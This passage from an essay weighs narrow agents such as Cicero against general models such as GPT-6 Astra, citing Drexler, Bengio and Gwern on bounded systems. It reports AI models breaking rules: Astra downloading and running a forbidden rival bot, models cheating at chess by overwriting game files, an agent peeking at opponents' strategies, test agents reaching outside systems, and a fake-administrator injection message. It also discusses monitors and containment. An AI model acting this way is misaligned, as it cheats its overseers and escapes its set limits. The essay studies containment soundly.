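3. The software accepts only legal orders, so the worst order Cicero can give will cost somebody units or supply centres.
4. This would still be true if Meta had trained the planner badly or given it the wrong goal, because the planner would have nothing else to work with.
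5. A general model can also write programs, use websites and look for security flaws. If the software around it leaves a way to use those abilities, a failure can spread beyond the game.

Someone who runs Cicero doesn't need to be sure that its goals are right, as long as they can accept the harm it could do within a game. The main risk comes from its messages, because real people read them. Meta used filters to block abusive ones.

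In the harness by Duffy and colleagues, a general model, like Cicero, produces only orders and messages, so it can't browse the web during a game. Its wider abilities matter if someone makes a mistake with the software. If an engineer accidentally connected Cicero to a computer's command line, it would type Diplomacy chat into it, but a frontier model would know how to use it. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims leading results for the model in computer use, browsing, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the model keeps these abilities while it plays a board game.

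A general model can also misuse the chat. The fake administrator's command that worked on Mistral-Small 31 per cent of the time was sent as an ordinary game message. Cicero would be very unlikely to write such a command, because it learned to write from players' conversations.

The chance of an incident outside the game is roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(incident) = P(opening) × P(attempt | opening) × P(success | attempt)

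An opening is any route out of the game that the developers left by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in 100 has an opening, that the model tries to use it one time in 100, and that half of those attempts succeed. The chance of an incident is then one in 20,000 per run, but the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs is 39 per cent. Cicero's chance of succeeding in such an attempt is practically zero, so extra openings make no difference. The developers of a general model have to keep both openings and attempts rare, and rarer still as people use the model more.

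Gaps that let agents out of a test environment also tend to recur, because developers copy a faulty set-up from one run to the next. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents under test had reached real outside systems, OpenAI in its August technical report on the attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and Anthropic in a disclosure of 30 July.

### How Astra came to use another bot's code

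The StarSkirmish project provided a smaller and more public example in October 2026 in Hillclimb, the StarCraft contest without a time limit. Models in Hillclimb may not read the source code of established bots.

On 2 October GPT-6 Astra was losing to human-written bots. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, then posted that it had "cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust", the highest-rated of those bots, according to La Nación. He restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

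Press accounts differ on what Astra did with the copy. Bauer writes that it worked Stardust's code into its own program. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* and Playtech report that it ran Stardust in place of its own bot. In that case, Clubic points out, any win would really have belonged to Stardust's author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen.

People had taken the same shortcut in 2018, when, according to Bauer, barely altered copies of Nielsen's bot Locutus flooded StarCraft tournaments. In response, Nielsen licensed his next bot, Stardust, so that anyone can use the code but needs his written consent to enter a modified version in a StarCraft AI competition.

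The evidence does not support McPheeters's statement that Astra "got frustrated". *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026), a Russian news report, cautions that the published accounts give a sequence of events but don't prove emotion or an intention to break the rules. The accounts also don't include the instructions Astra received. If those instructions banned reading source code, Astra broke a rule it had been given. If the ban appeared only on the project's website, the organiser had left something important out of the instructions. A programmer who was free to use the internet would look for existing code too.

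The episode required an opening, an attempt and the ability to succeed. Clubic infers that Astra had network access, which was the opening. Astra also had to find the right program and get it running. Pluto, the self-trained agent that later beat Astra's bot, could not have done any of this because it can only play Brood War.

The incident did little harm, briefly spoiling one experiment that the organiser repaired the same day. It is useful as evidence because it resembles other cases. Fortune (2025) describes a test by Palisade Research in which several general models had to beat the chess engine Stockfish and could type commands into the computer that ran the game. Many cheated by asking Stockfish for their next move or overwriting the game's files, whereas a program that could only send chess moves would have lost.

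Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* concludes that recent models tend to respond to obstacles by looking for forbidden shortcuts instead of reporting that they are stuck. In Palisade's chess test, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37 per cent of its games and DeepSeek R1 in about 11 per cent. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for StarSkirmish, so it is unclear whether Astra's copying was typical.

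### Drexler, Bengio and Gwern on bounded systems

Researchers were debating whether to build bounded systems before Cicero existed. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative to a single general agent. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, sets out the reasoning in a few steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, which he calls services.
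2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it.
3. Automating it speeds up the creation of further services.
4. The end result is a set of services that covers every task, including the task of developing new ones.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes agents as one class of product among others, not as what drives progress. On this view, society has general intelligence because it can produce a service for any task, and no single system has to be able to do everything. Cicero would be a service for playing Diplomacy, and someone who needed a StarCraft player would order a different service.

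Drexler argues that developers can limit a service's task without limiting its knowledge of the world. A translation system, for example, learns from all kinds of text and may translate better because of it, but its job is still to translate. A general model in a Diplomacy harness could also count as a bounded service, though the bound would come from the task and the software around the model, as it did for Astra. Drexler accepts that services reduce the problem of controlling powerful agents but don't solve it, and that they could help people who want to do harm.

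Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues would limit agency instead of breadth. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world from observations without pursuing goals in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty, which should prevent overconfident answers.

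A Scientist AI could have far more knowledge than Cicero and still be less of an agent, since Cicero chooses every order and message to improve its own result. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent like Astra downloaded a file, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the download would cause harm, and the software would block it if the estimate was too high.

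A guardrail of this kind has to be very accurate, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 95 per cent of these but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only about 9 per cent of the blocked actions would be harmful (0.00095 out of 0.01094), and many users would want to switch the guardrail off.

That temptation is central to the case against bounded systems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues against relying on tools, which calculate an answer and leave people to act on it. Branwen expects tools to lose to agents for two reasons.

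One reason is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time each decision needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed this way. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, the human partner at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, the human's mistakes increasingly decided games.

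Whether a person can approve each of an agent's actions depends on the task. Cicero sent about 130 messages in a league game of 1.8 hours. A person who took 20 seconds to approve each one would need 43 minutes, which is tedious but possible. Pluto makes about four decisions a second, so nobody could approve them individually.

Gwern's other reason is that agents become more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up will learn more efficiently than one that can't. He also gives a short proof that an agent can do everything a tool can, since it can always limit itself to giving answers, and that it does better wherever acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

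The proof compares only how well the systems perform, not what happens when they fail. A command line makes a chess-playing model stronger, but it also lets the model overwrite the game. Gwern's argument is also about a system's ability to act, not its breadth. Cicero and Pluto both act without human approval, though they are extremely narrow. His essay is therefore a stronger argument against Bengio's proposal, or against a Cicero that only advised a human player, than against Cicero itself.

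### Objections to choosing a narrow agent

Cicero's tricks would hardly carry over to another version of Diplomacy, let alone to real life, as some people replied to critics who objected in November 2022 that Meta had trained a machine to manipulate people. Cicero's language model talks about provinces and fleets, and it persuaded people less often than other people did.

But Cicero's method is less tied to the game. Cicero decides what another player should do, writes a message to bring it about, and discards messages that give too much away. Its developers could apply the same steps to sales calls or fraud if they had a large enough record of such conversations. The resulting agent would be just as narrow and would only send messages, but those messages would harm the people who received them. Restricting an agent to one task therefore doesn't make it safe if the task itself is harmful.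 Drexler makes a related point when he lists seductive and addictive applications among the risks of bounded services.

A narrow agent also has no wider values that could lead it to refuse a harmful request, though this hardly matters in a board game. If a cheater used several copies of Cicero to take over a table in an online league, the copies would keep playing, but a general model might object if it understood the plan.

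Outside games, a narrow agent's inability to refuse matters a great deal. In 2022 a small drug-design company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that it had changed its molecule-generating program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the program produced some 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents. The only protection for a program of this kind is to control who can use it.

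General models refuse many harmful requests, but their training doesn't guarantee that they always will. OpenAI describes Astra as the world's most aligned model, yet a month after its release Astra broke the rules of a game experiment by running another programmer's bot. That is much less serious than helping to make a weapon, and a model that does the first might well refuse the second. Still, a developer who relies on a model's values instead of containment is depending on something that nobody can yet measure well.

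Another objection is that a narrow agent's skills may spread to general systems. Meta published Cicero's code, *DipLLM* trained a language model on positions and values from specialised Diplomacy agents, and Astra acquired Stardust's skill by downloading it. A general system can absorb a narrow one or call it as a tool, and it then has both the skill and the breadth.

This is true, but each transfer adds only one skill. Adding Stardust to a general model makes it better at StarCraft but not at anything else. Developers of an agent for a sensitive task would have good reason to keep its weights and data private. A licence is weak protection, since Nielsen's conditions did not stop the download.

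The objection most likely to decide the matter is about money. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Few people would pay for a new Cicero before trying a general model, since trying one costs almost nothing.

The outcome depends on how large the possible losses are and who bears them. Suppose a narrow agent costs $500,000 to develop and will do a job 10,000 times, which adds $50 to each use, and that it otherwise costs the same to run as a general model. It is worth buying if it avoids more than $50 of expected losses per use. In a Diplomacy league, it won't. In a job with access to a payment system, a general model might cause a $10 million loss once in 100,000 uses. That is $100 per use, so the narrow agent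 is cheaper. (The figures are invented.)

The calculation changes if somebody else pays for the loss. A company that doesn't have to compensate the victims will save its $500,000. Liability rules could therefore affect the choice between narrow and general agents more than any benchmark would.

### Options between a narrow agent and an unrestricted model

Developers can get part of a narrow agent's safety without building one from nothing:

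| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A general model with restricted tools | Fluent conversation, flexible reasoning and easy upgrades | Useful tools, and any protection if the restrictions fail |
| A small model trained from a large one for a single task | Part of the large model's skill, at a low running cost | Flexibility, since a new task needs new training |
| A program that a general model writes | Fixed behaviour that people can read and test | Conversation, and strength against the best self-trained agents |

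Restricting tools is the quickest option. *From Winning to Understanding* describes a benchmark for the strategy game Red Alert in which language models issue only a limited number of high-level commands, which ordinary software carries out the same way every time. A StarSkirmish organiser could similarly give each model a compiler, its match records and compiled opponents on an offline machine. This would have prevented Astra from downloading Stardust, but also from looking up legitimate documentation online.

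Restricting a general agent doesn't remove its abilities, so the restrictions have to hold every time. *A real-time strategy game that AI agents can play* (__cayenne__, 2026) reports that GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance during the *LLM Skirmish* coding contest. Restrictions may fail against a model that looks for a way around them in every round, even if they are enough for one that never looks.

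In the second option, distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one that has performed the task many times. At the earlier estimate of about $83 for a game of Diplomacy with o3 in every seat, 1,000 games would cost about $83,000 and give 7,000 examples of one player's whole game. That removes the need for an archive like the one Meta licensed, but the small model would also learn the large model's faults, such as broken promises and invalid orders. It would also learn to negotiate only from conversations between models.

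How narrow a small Diplomacy model is depends on its earlier training. A small language model already trained on much of the internet can still write some code after developers train it on Diplomacy, because further training doesn't reliably remove existing skills. A network trained from random weights on Diplomacy alone would be as contained as Cicero, but it would need far more examples and would probably talk less well.

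With the third option, the general model is used only to write the program. Astra's StarCraft bot can't browse the web or copy anyone's files unless its code includes instructions to do so, which people can look for. One long-running university contest for StarCraft bots publishes every entry's source code and forbids bots to read or write files outside their assigned folders.

At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 25 hours to read a 10,000-line program, and could still miss a well-hidden fault. This option also suits Diplomacy less well than StarCraft, because a program with fixed rules could plan the orders but not hold the conversations. A developer would have to add a language model for the messages, which brings back some of the risk.

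Astra copied Stardust while developing its bot, when it still had its tools and network connection. Organisers who choose this option therefore have to restrict the model while it writes the bot and check the bot afterwards.
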